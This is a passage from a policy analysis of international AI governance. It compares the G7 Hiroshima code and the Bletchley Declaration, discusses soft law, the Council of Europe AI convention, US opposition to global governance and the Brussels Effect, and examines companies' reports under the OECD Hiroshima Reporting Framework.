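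The plan for testing models before release is in a separate text, which involved ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies. China, India and Brazil were not among them. The UK government's statement of that session is more specific than the declaration. Governments planned to build their ability to test models, work towards shared methods, and share results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely. According to the chair's summary, the companies would support independent evaluation of their next models.

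Even this statement is softer than the chair's summary of it. According to the summary, countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of new models before release, whereas in the statement governments "plan, depending on their circumstances", to invest in testing, and recognise that they have a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations happen. No company committed to holding back a model that did badly in a test.

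Participants also discussed stronger measures, which the chair listed for future summits. Several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Someone suggested that governments might presume models dangerous until developers had proved them safe, so that a model would have to pass "gates" before release. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or to set limits on how often a model may fail or surprise its makers. The chair's summary does not name the supporters of each idea, and none became part of the declaration.

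### The two sets of texts side by side

| | Hiroshima texts | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Developers, and to some extent everyone who builds or uses AI | Mainly the signatory governments |
| Systems covered | "The most advanced AI systems" | AI in general, then frontier AI, including some narrow systems |
| Risks named | Seven kinds to test for, from weapons to bias | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation; general social concerns |
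| Detail of the measures | Eleven actions, most with examples | Testing, evaluation and transparency, without specifics |
| Membership | The G7 and the EU, with 69 countries and the EU in the Friends Group | 29 countries and the EU |
| Monitoring | Tools for companies to report on themselves | None |
| Planned follow-up | A policy framework and work plan by the end of 2023, and reviews of the texts | A meeting in 2024 and further summits |
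| National differences | Countries may implement the actions in their own ways | Countries may classify risks and make policy in their own ways |

The Hiroshima AI Process code is addressed mainly to AI companies, while the Bletchley Declaration mainly commits governments. A company could turn the Hiroshima code into a list of tasks for its departments, but it would find very little to do in the Bletchley Declaration. The G7 governments undertook little beyond monitoring tools and reviews, whereas the Bletchley governments made promises about research and future cooperation.

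The Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code both define the systems they cover vaguely. This causes more trouble for the code, since developers have to judge for themselves whether it applies to them. Classifying a particular model as frontier AI under the declaration makes very little difference, because no specific duty follows. The declaration is clearer about narrow AI, which the G7 did not mention.

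The Bletchley Declaration and the G7 code of conduct both name cyberattacks, biological threats and disinformation as risks. The code adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and treats bias and privacy as risks that developers should test for. The declaration is more explicit about loss of control. The code's closest equivalent is the risk of models copying themselves or training other models, and the code does not use the word "catastrophic".

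The Bletchley Declaration refers to human rights and fundamental freedoms but does not mention democracy. The G7 code lists threats to "democratic values" among its seven risks, and in December 2023 G7 ministers presented the Hiroshima process as proof that "democracies can act quickly". Because China and Saudi Arabia took part at Bletchley, a sentence on protecting democracy would have been difficult to agree on.

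Christodorescu and colleagues thought the G7 code stood out from most AI principles for its "relative specificity" about who is responsible and what they should do. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that the Bletchley Declaration would have no "real impact on how AI is regulated", and that the EU's AI Act, a new American executive order and the G7 texts all had more substance. The comparison with the AI Act and the executive order is a little unfair, because governments wrote those to have legal effect. The comparison with the G7 texts, which are just as voluntary as the declaration, seems right. For example, the code describes what should go into a transparency report, while the declaration leaves companies to decide what transparency means.

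**Membership.** In 2023 the declaration had by far the wider support, but the Friends Group now has more members. According to the list from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, every Bletchley country except Brazil, China and Saudi Arabia had joined the group by August 2026. The declaration's remaining advantage in membership is therefore mainly that it includes China. The Bletchley countries also agreed to a specific text, whereas members of the Friends Group support the "spirit" of a process.

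The G7 promised tools to help companies account for what they do, which led to the Reporting Framework. The Bletchley governments set up nothing comparable. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* described the Korean summit as a chance to monitor progress on the declaration's principles, but the declaration sets no reporting duty or indicators and assigns no one to check progress. Neither group arranged for anyone to check on the governments, which matters more for the declaration because governments are responsible for keeping most of its promises.

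**Planned follow-up.** In their statement of 30 October, the leaders of the G7 (2023) told ministers to finish a policy framework and a work plan within two months, and to consult governments and other groups beyond the G7. The G7 meets every year under a rotating presidency and could also give tasks to the OECD's staff. The Bletchley process had no permanent organisation and depended on a country volunteering to host each summit. By the time the UK announced the declaration, South Korea and France had volunteered to host the next two.

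G7 members share a list of actions but are free to decide how to carry them out. The Bletchley countries have more freedom because they share an agenda but no such list, and they may even disagree about which risks are serious. According to the chair's summary, many participants at the summit thought that interoperability "does not require complete uniformity" between countries. It still requires some common tests or documents, but the declaration contains none and does not use the word "interoperability".

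### Whether the texts conflict

The declaration doesn't contradict the Hiroshima texts, and every G7 member supported both. A company that publishes a full transparency report under the code has probably also done what the Bletchley governments encourage. But a short statement of plans might satisfy the declaration and still lack the evaluation results expected under the code.

The two groups of governments mostly divided the work. The G7 wrote guidance for companies, and the Bletchley countries took on the science and the diplomacy, including talks with China. The clearest evidence that people saw it this way is in the British chair's summary, which records that participants expected the Hiroshima principles and code to "establish a baseline" for leading developers and looked forward to building on them. Because this expectation appears only in that summary, it doesn't show that China or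 any other particular country accepted the code as a baseline.

Neither the code nor the declaration specifies what should happen when a model turns out to be too dangerous to release. Under the code, the developer decides, and in the declaration governments promise only to act "as appropriate". The "gates" that participants discussed at Bletchley would have addressed this directly.

The boundary between the two efforts has also become less clear. G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026 to discuss AI security, and their chair issued a statement on the safety of frontier AI, according to a Japanese news site (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). One option under consideration was a high-level group of specialists. If the G7 sets one up, it would do work on frontier risks that the Bletchley countries had planned to do with China.

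## Three views of what declarations can do

The Hiroshima and Bletchley texts left companies and governments free to carry on much as before, and people who follow AI policy disagree about what this means. Some see a weak shared text as a normal first step towards shared rules. Others think it lets governments avoid making rules at all. A third group doesn't want shared rules and thinks it is legitimate, or even useful, for countries' rules to differ.

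### From a shared vocabulary to shared law

Japan's government, the OECD and G7 ministers think non-binding texts gradually bring national rules closer together. The ministers called for interoperable frameworks at Takasaki, six months before the Hiroshima texts existed. In a December 2025 declaration quoted by CAIDP, they credited the Reporting Framework with "facilitating user trust by reinforcing accountability".

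In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) describe in detail how a voluntary code could have this effect. Their argument has four steps when combined with what the G7 and the OECD have built since.

The first step is a shared vocabulary, because if one country's law covers "advanced" AI and another's covers "general-purpose" AI, a developer can't easily tell whether both apply to its model. Habuka and Socol de la Osa want the G7 to add a glossary to the Code of Conduct, or a common method for classifying systems by the factors that make them risky. When they wrote, the EU and the United States were already working on a joint list of 65 terms.

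Companies that report under the OECD's Reporting Framework all answer the same questions, so they produce similar documents about testing, security and incidents. A regulator who later needs this information could accept those documents, or at least request it in the same form.

Technical standards then turn general requests into procedures. A request to "test your system for cyber risks" doesn't specify how, but a published test method gives engineers steps to follow and auditors a way to check the result. The International Organization for Standardization published a standard for managing AI systems in December 2023.

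The last step is law, where a legislature can cite the code by name, copy its content, or align a few of its own provisions with it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa saw an opportunity for this in the EU's AI Act, which requires codes of practice and gives international standards a role in shaping them. Japan's ministries had by then included the Hiroshima principles in their guidelines for business, though these are also voluntary.

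The code could also matter before any legislature acts. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model could write the eleven actions into its contract, which would legally bind the supplier to carry them out. A court deciding whether a developer had been careless might treat the code as evidence of what careful developers do.

Supporters also argue that seven countries and the EU are enough to start this. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, the seven produced about 26 percent of the world's GDP in 2023, and most of the global companies developing advanced AI are based in them. If those jurisdictions alone accepted the same documents, much of the duplicated work would disappear, although China is an obvious omission from the group.

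### Why governments choose soft law

The argument depends on soft law being a sensible choice. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, define hard law as rules that are legally binding, are precise, and give a third party, such as a court, the job of interpreting or enforcing them. Soft law is weaker on one or more of these features. Their term is broader than the usual one, because a binding treaty with vague duties and no court would also count as fairly soft.

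They give several reasons why governments often prefer the softer forms, and each fits the events of 2023 well. Soft law is easier to agree on, and the G7 leaders, who asked for a process in May, had a code by the end of October. It also helps governments cope with uncertainty, and in 2023 nobody knew what the next models would be able to do. It requires governments to give up less sovereignty. It also makes compromise easier between governments that want different things, such as the EU, which was finishing a long statute, and Japan, which preferred guidelines.

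This explains why governments chose non-binding texts, but it doesn't show that such texts lead to binding rules. A government might choose soft law as a first step or because it never intended to go further, and the text would look the same in both cases.

Another difficulty with the evidence for convergence is that the code may have been based on the national policies it is compared with. Habuka and Socol de la Osa found a high degree of interoperability between the code and national frameworks across the G7, but they also write that the code "builds upon and aligns closely with existing policies" in those countries. If the drafters took the code's contents from those policies, a close match is to be expected and is not evidence of the code's influence. Vague wording makes a match easier still. The code is compatible with both the AI Act and the absence of any AI act, but that compatibility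 does not bring the two approaches closer.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa partly concede this, writing that the code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They reply that the G7 can make it more specific, and much of their article lists ways to do so, from the glossary to common risk management methods. This is a fair answer in principle, because governments can sharpen a vague text they have already agreed more easily than they can negotiate a precise one from nothing, but they still have to do that work. Some opportunities to use the code have also been lost since 2024. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the American executive order in the same month.

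### Declarations as a substitute for law

Campaigners for binding rules are less patient. In June 2025, CAIDP called on the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into law. It wanted G7 countries to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, ban uses of AI that violate human rights, and create a duty to shut down systems that escape human control. The ban and the shutdown duty would settle in advance some of the decisions that the Code of Conduct leaves to developers.

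The stronger version of this position is that declarations do some harm. They hide disagreement, because governments can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it, as they could with the "respective" policies promised at Bletchley. Declarations may also delay binding rules. A minister who has just hosted a summit can tell worried voters that the government is acting, and a company can tell legislators that it already follows an international code. Political scientists have seen similar behaviour in other fields. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) mentions that states sometimes "placate constituents by shifting to a toothless forum".

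CAIDP's own criticism is milder. It called the first company reports "a meaningful step" but argues that the G7 stopped too early.

The main problem with the claim that declarations delay binding rules is that it assumes those rules would otherwise have existed. The EU signed both texts in 2023 and still adopted its AI Act the following year, so signing evidently doesn't stop a government that wants to legislate. A government that doesn't want to legislate might have done nothing even without a declaration. Advocates of binding rules can answer that many governments are undecided and short of time, and that a voluntary text could lead them to wait. That seems plausible, but to show it, someone would need to find a government that dropped or postponed a law and gave the voluntary texts as a reason.

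Some advocates want a central international body as well as a treaty. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called in November 2026 for a multilateral framework within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). China also wants the United Nations to be the main venue. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* attributes this largely to self-interest, since rules made by consensus would dilute American influence and earn China goodwill. Selfish motives don't make a proposal bad, but they affect how far a government's rivals will trust the resulting institution.

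### The case for and against a central institution

Cihon and colleagues looked at what trade, environmental and other agreements suggest about centralising AI governance. They use "fragmentation" to mean a patchwork of international bodies that differ in scope, membership and often rules. This is a different problem from differing national laws, but the two are related because governments that belong to different bodies have fewer occasions to align their laws.

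The best argument for a central body is that it can be powerful. The World Trade Organization's rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures that might conflict with them. Separate bodies can work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to agree on an amendment that dealt with the conflict.

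A single body is also easier to take part in. Poorer countries and campaign groups can't send experts to every meeting, and each new forum needs its own machine learning specialists, who are scarce.

Central institutions, however, are slow to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent tariff cut, while in the trade round that began in 1986, it took 91 months for 125 parties to agree on a 38 percent cut. AI would change a great deal during negotiations that long. Once built, a central institution may also adapt badly, and a company that wants to influence it has only one place to lobby.

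Governments also have to choose between wide membership and demanding rules. Cihon and colleagues point to the Paris Agreement on climate change. Its negotiators kept legal obligations to a minimum so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left anyway. The countries where the leading AI developers are based might stay out of a treaty strict enough to satisfy campaigners, and a treaty they would accept might require little more than the Bletchley Declaration does.

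They concluded that a well-designed central body could be an improvement, but that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because an ineffective institution can block better efforts. They recommended watching whether the existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to. They also warned that the real problem might be geopolitical. If the most powerful states don't want to be bound, creating a new institution will not change their minds.

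### The Council of Europe's convention

The text of a binding alternative already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Countries outside Europe can join.

Parties to the convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement. Habuka and Socol de la Osa list the main duties: transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, assessment of risks and impacts, and remedies for people whose rights AI systems violate. None of the Hiroshima or Bletchley promises includes a remedy for the person harmed. A Conference of the Parties follows up on how governments apply the convention, according to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

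The convention has large exemptions. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. Security agencies handle several of the dangers that worried the Bletchley governments, such as offensive cyber capabilities.

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but it lets each party choose whether to apply the same obligations to other companies or deal with the risks by "other appropriate measures". The few choices on record already differ, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them.

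Twenty-one parties had signed by June 2026, when Albania joined, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They include the EU and the four G7 members outside it (Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), but not China. A signatory must ratify before the obligations bind it. In late October 2026 the Dutch database listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026.

According to the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry in Kris Yotam's wiki, the convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states. It enters into force roughly three months after the fifth. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least four more ratifications are needed. Ten parties signed the treaty on the first day, more than two years ago, but it still binds nobody and can't take effect before 2027.

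Abbott and Snidal's three features show how the convention compares with the 2023 texts.

| Text | Legally binding | Precise | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Conduct | No | Partly: eleven actions, many of them hedged | The OECD publishes companies' own reports |
| Bletchley Declaration | No | Hardly | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for those that ratify, once in force | Partly: general duties that each party carries out in its own way | A Conference of the Parties, made up of governments |

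The convention is stronger than the declarations mainly because it will be binding. It otherwise has much in common with them, including the freedom it leaves to national governments. Two parties could both comply and still have quite different rules for the same company, which weakens the argument that a treaty would end fragmentation. Unlike either of the 2023 texts, the convention would give some people legal rights against a government.

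### National rules as experiments and as sovereignty

American officials reject the aim that supporters of declarations and supporters of treaties share. They came to this position gradually. In February 2025 the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, though according to CSIS it had not yet explicitly rejected global governance. That July the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to criticize international efforts that promoted "burdensome regulations" and "vague 'codes of conduct'". In September Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

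Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest statement of this view in New Delhi, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He described the international efforts as either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of self-determination. In his view, a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Trump was blunter at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported.

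Officials have left some room for cooperation. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June 2026 that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but was discussing with other countries how to coordinate on cyber threats, risks to infrastructure and deepfakes. It had not decided how to proceed, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Later that month Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit in Washington and urged free-market countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The administration evidently does not object to declarations when it agrees with their content.

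A more academic argument for differing rules is that governments learn from one another's experiments. Cihon and colleagues describe the case for "polycentric" governance, in which many bodies make decisions at different levels, try different policies and copy what works. With a technology this new, nobody can be confident that the first widely adopted rule will be the best. If every country had adopted the same audit requirement in 2023, researchers would have no country without it to use as a comparison.

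But countries can only learn from each other's experiments if the results are recorded in a usable form. If one country counts AI incidents and its neighbour doesn't, or defines them differently, nobody can tell whose law worked better. The case for experiments therefore partly supports the common vocabulary and reporting that supporters of the Hiroshima process want. Some risks also cross borders. Bad rules for hiring software mostly harm a country's own job applicants, but weak controls on a model that helps with cyberattacks could harm people anywhere. Helberg seems to partly accept this point, given his short list of topics for coordination.

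The argument from sovereignty has a different weakness, which is that a country may have the legal right to make its own AI rules but little practical power over the systems its people use. The same administration wants other countries to adopt American technology, and CSIS describes its export policy as an attempt to set standards in practice by spreading American products. Kratsios told the audience in New Delhi that this would leave them in control, saying "They build it; it's yours." But in June 2026 the US government barred non-Americans from two of Anthropic's models on unspecified security grounds, and the company suspended access for all customers in order to comply. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told the Associated Press that countries cut off from advanced models "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position" (*AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks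 on American dominance*, ABC News, 2026).

Defenders of national rules could reply that countries should build more of their own AI, as several governments are now trying to do, and that no international text would have prevented the American order. Both points are reasonable, although few countries can afford to build frontier models.

### Market size and the Brussels Effect

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, attributes converging rules to the Brussels Effect, "the EU's unilateral power to regulate global markets", as quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act*. Declarations play almost no part in her explanation.

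The Brussels effect works in two stages. A foreign company that wants to sell in the EU has to follow EU rules there. If making separate versions of a product would cost more than making one strict version, the company follows the EU's rules everywhere, which Bradford calls the de facto effect. The company then has a reason to want the same rules at home, where its local competitors may be following looser ones. Other governments may adopt similar laws, which is the de jure effect. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Brussels Effect Revisited* explains that this can happen without any formal agreement, even in countries that would have refused such rules in a negotiation.

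For its rules to spread abroad, the EU needs more than a large market. It also needs the expertise to enforce the rules, the will to make them strict, a target, such as consumers, that can't move away as easily as capital often can, and a product that companies don't find worth splitting into regional versions. The last condition is the uncertain one for AI. Training a frontier model is expensive enough that a developer would rather do it once, so rules about training data or testing may well spread. Labels, user rights and features are easier to vary by country, and a company can release a feature late in Europe or not at all.

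Before the AI Act became law, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) considered whether other countries might copy it and whether companies might change their products worldwide to comply with it. The EU's governments were hopeful and advertised the finished Act as one that "can set a global standard", according to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*. Later writers are more sceptical. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that the Act was "inspiring few others", with Peru the main exception and only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. But legislative copying is only half of Bradford's theory. Companies could be changing their products worldwide because of the Act even if no parliament had copied it.

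If her account is right, supporters of the Hiroshima process can't simply take the credit if national laws come to resemble each other, because the EU's market may be the cause. People who value local rules also have reason to dislike her account. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from a Washington think tank, calls the effect "regulatory imperialism" and argues that copying the EU's privacy law has already done poorer countries serious harm. Countries with small markets had no vote on the EU's rules and could not easily ignore them.

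### Rules written by countries in the room

The G7 faces a similar complaint because its members wrote the Hiroshima principles and then invited other countries to support them. At the UN in September 2025, China warned that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Iraq, speaking for the G77, a large group of developing countries, made much the same point and asked for practical steps on infrastructure and skills. In November 2026 Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's report of a summit she hosted.

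The complaint is partly about fairness, since people should have a say in rules that affect them. It is also practical, because rules written without poor countries are likely to leave out their concerns. The seven risks to test for under the Hiroshima principles include a model's capacity to copy itself, but a government in a poor country may care more about whether a model works in local languages or whether the country can get computing power at all.

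The G7's defence is that the code applies only to companies that choose to follow it, most of which are in G7 countries, so governments elsewhere lose nothing. Japan also opened the Friends Group to those governments, and Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea joined some of the discussions at the June 2026 G7 summit as invited guests. Habuka and Socol de la Osa add that a group of democracies can defend human rights in a way that a body with authoritarian members can't.

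This defence works better for the current code than for the one its supporters hope for, because the complaint gets stronger as the Hiroshima process succeeds. If the eleven actions become technical standards and then law, a software firm in Nairobi that wants to sell to Europe or Japan will have to meet terms its government had no part in writing. Friends Group members could support or decline a finished text, and guests at a summit don't decide what the communiqué says.

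Moving everything to the UN would give these countries a seat, but it would also mean weaker agreements. CSIS described the text that set up the UN's dialogue on AI, which leaves out military uses, as a "minimum common denominator". But small countries can't staff all the separate forums that exist now. A government with two AI officials is probably better off with one weak global forum than with six stronger ones it can't attend, though it may get neither.

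### Four questions on which the views differ

Some of this disagreement is about values, and evidence will not settle it. Someone who thinks each nation should decide for itself may accept incompatible rules even if they are expensive. But the three positions also imply different accounts of what has happened since 2023.

| Question | If shared texts bring rules closer | If declarations hide disagreement and delay law | If differing national rules are legitimate or useful |
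|---|---|---|---|
| Do companies change what they do? | Yes: they publish comparable reports, and some change their practices to have something to report | Very little: they describe what they were already doing | Mainly where customers or national laws give them a reason |
| Do governments keep to what they signed? | Mostly, because they meet again and care about their reputation | They keep the cheap promises and postpone the rest | Only while it suits them, and a new government may withdraw |
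| Can national laws be traced to the declarations? | Yes: laws and guidelines cite the texts or borrow their wording | Rarely, and some governments use the texts as a reason to wait | Rarely: laws follow domestic politics or the rules of a large market |
| Do the resulting rules work together across borders? | Increasingly: regulators accept the same tests and documents | No, and they will not without a treaty or a common institution | In places, through agreements on particular harms and through the market |

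The number of reports companies publish is weak evidence that the G7 code changed their behaviour, because companies can report practices they already had. A practice that a company began after 2023, and that the company or an outsider links to the code, would be much stronger evidence.

A statute's requirements for risk assessment and transparency could come from the Hiroshima code, the OECD principles, the AI Act or common sense. An explicit citation of a declaration, or wording that first appeared in it, would be better evidence of its influence. If Bradford's theory is right, laws outside Europe should resemble the AI Act more than the Hiroshima code, and companies should apply European rules in countries that never adopted them.

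## Do companies act differently? Evidence from the Hiroshima reports

The most direct evidence on whether the Code of Conduct changes what companies do comes from reports the companies wrote about themselves. The OECD had published 60 of these by the end of November 2026. They are a decent guide to what the participating companies say they do about AI risks. They give much less evidence of whether the code caused any company to do it, largely because the OECD's questions were not about that.

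### How the Reporting Framework works

The OECD publishes each organisation's answers to its questionnaire in full, under the organisation's name. The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions under seven themes:

- risk identification and evaluation
- risk management and information security
- transparency reporting on advanced AI systems
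- organisational governance and the handling of incidents
- content authentication and provenance
- research and investment to make AI safer and reduce harm to society
- "advancing human and global interests", which covers beneficial uses and public education

Together, the themes cover all eleven actions in the code. Almost every question required a written answer, which could be any length. For example, the OECD asked how an organisation tests whether a system is fit to leave development, but the organisation could write about any system it chose or describe its practices in general.

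The G7 wrote the code for developers of the most advanced systems, but the Reporting Framework is open to almost anyone who builds or uses AI. The main outside assessment is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), on the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues at the Brookings Institution, the Center for Democracy and Technology and elsewhere. It explains that the OECD counts as "advanced" any system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, which describes most AI in use. An organisation must also be based in an OECD country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group), or in a country that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. These rules exclude Chinese developers but admit Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which has reported twice.

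The OECD checks very little. Under its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff verify that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The organisation attests that its answers are accurate, and the OECD may ask for supporting material, which it doesn't publish. A report claiming that 50 people tested a company's models for dangerous capabilities would pass these checks even if only two had.

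The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving inaccurate answers, for acting in ways that don't match its report, or for not reporting for over a year. But the OECD hasn't assigned anyone to look for inaccuracies. It also warns that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

### Who has reported

Participation has grown since the OECD tested a draft of the questionnaire in 2024, though not by very much.

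| Stage | Date | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 2024 | 20 organisations from 10 countries |
| First reports | By the end of April 2025 | 19 reports |
| First round in full | February to December 2025 | 25 reports, including the first 19 |
| Pledges to use version 2.0 | May 2026 | More than 50 organisations |
| Reports under version 2.0 | June to September 2026 | 31 reports |
| Later reports | November 2026 | 4 reports |

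Participation changed a lot between the rounds. Going by the OECD's list of reports, about 16 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in the summer of 2026, and about 15 of that summer's 31 were new. The other nine from the first round, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, had gone more than a year without a new report by the end of November.

Nine of the newcomers are French, although no French organisation reported in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris. Japan started the Hiroshima process, and Japanese organisations submitted nine of the 25 reports in the first round and seven of the 31 in the second. This suggests that companies report partly because their own government encourages them to, which is a different motive from finding the code useful. Italy doesn't fit this pattern, because no Italian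 organisation has reported even though Italy held the presidency while the OECD developed the framework. No British organisation has reported either.

When it launched version 2.0, the OECD (2026) named the organisations that had pledged to report. Six months later, only about 20 of the roughly 55 had reported. Amazon, Mistral AI, Capgemini and Zalando were among those that had not. The pledge had no deadline. The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September from organisations that wanted to appear in its next analysis, and later set a cut-off of 15 January 2027, so some may still report. More than a dozen organisations that were not on the list also reported, including Anthropic. The pledges were therefore a poor guide to who would report, even though filling in a questionnaire is one of the easier commitments a company can make.

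Among the leading developers, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reported in both rounds. Google reported in 2025 and apparently again in 2026. Amazon reported only in 2025, and the Canadian developer Cohere only in 2026. Meta and xAI haven't reported at all. Meta's absence is more surprising than xAI's because Meta helped shape the questionnaire, according to *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025).

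A company that is proud of its safety work has more reason to volunteer a report than one that isn't, so even if every report were accurate, the companies that report would probably be more careful than the rest of the industry.

### What the OECD found

The OECD published its analysis of the first 20 reports in September 2025. According to its press release, larger firms tended to have more advanced practices (OECD, 2025). This is plausible but is based on very few small organisations. In Bogen and colleagues' table of the reports, only five of those 20 organisations had fewer than 250 employees, and one of those was the school.

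In its summary of the analysis, the OECD also saw "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency". The reports can't really support this, because showing a shift would require knowing how much these companies disclosed before 2025. Several of them had already been publishing long documents about their models for years. The OECD also runs the framework, so it isn't a neutral judge of the framework's success.

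The findings from 2026 are more specific because the OECD changed the questions. Two articles by its staff cover the 31 reports submitted between June and September. The first, *Inside AI risk management*, explains that several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers. Readers can therefore count how many organisations report a practice and see how they describe it.

The second article, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, deals with AI agents, systems that can plan and take actions with some independence, often by using other software. It has the clearest figures so far:

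- 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents.
- 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents.
- 16 of the 26 describe how they deal with agents when managing risks over a system's life.
- 8 of the 26 describe assessing the whole system around the model, including its tools, its data and the other systems it can reach.

The last practice is probably the most important. A model that only drafts emails may be fairly harmless, but it could do real damage if someone connects it to a company's payment system. One firm with fewer than ten employees reported that it examines what each AI tool "could do without human action", so such an assessment doesn't require a large safety team.

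Six of the organisations that use or build agents reported no specific practice for identifying the risks. They may have such practices but not have mentioned them, or they may rely on their general procedures. The omission is still informative because the organisations reported voluntarily and had good reason to appear careful.

These figures don't show that the Hiroshima process caused the practices. The G7 didn't mention agents in the code, and a company that sells agents has its own reasons to stop them from deleting customers' files. The OECD's direct question may have prompted a few organisations to think about the subject for the first time, but nobody has shown that it did.

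### Two answers to one question

The reports are supposed to let outsiders compare companies, but the opening question in the 2025 version shows how hard this was in practice. The OECD asked how each organisation defines and classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". The code doesn't define the unreasonable risks that developers are asked to avoid, so the answers could have shown which risks each company considers unreasonable.

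OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has several paragraphs on how the company classifies and handles risks. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them before further development. A more general system sorts risks into those OpenAI accepts, those it has to reduce, and those that require a redesign or that it should avoid. The report also lists eight kinds of risk, including help with cyber or biological attacks, loss of privacy, and bias. These paragraphs don't explain how OpenAI decides that a capability is "High" or that a safeguard is sufficient.

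Anthropic (2025) answered the same question in one sentence, which directs readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its Transparency Hub, part of the company's website. Most of its other answers also direct readers to that site. Its report is 10 pages long and OpenAI's is 30.

This doesn't show that Anthropic had weaker policies or disclosed less overall, and a reader who followed the link might have learned more than OpenAI's answer offers. But to compare the two companies, the reader has to find the matching material outside the questionnaire and decide which parts count as an answer. Common questions were meant to save readers that work. Anthropic can also change the web page at any time, so the link may no longer lead to what the company said in April 2025. The OECD's checks don't help, because a working link passes them.

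Only one of the eight questions in that first section has answers that can be compared at a glance. In that question, the OECD asked whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, and both companies answered yes.

Bogen and colleagues found similar problems in all 24 reports available at the time. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and about a third of the organisations relied heavily on links. Thirteen organisations wrote about company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on models. Eight wrote mostly as developers and six mostly as businesses that deploy AI, while the others mixed the two or did something else. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI.

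Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under close public scrutiny may give less detail, although they have the most staff to write it. These companies already publish policies and technical documents about their models and prefer to send readers to those documents. Smaller organisations had less to link to and more often answered the question directly.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* should make reports easier to compare. Organisations first state whether they are answering as model developers, application developers or deployers, and the OECD recommends questions for each role. The OECD now asks separately how an organisation decides that a severe risk has become "unreasonable". It also asks who has the authority to release a system and what evidence that person needs. These questions are useful because outsiders currently have little idea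 how most companies make these decisions.

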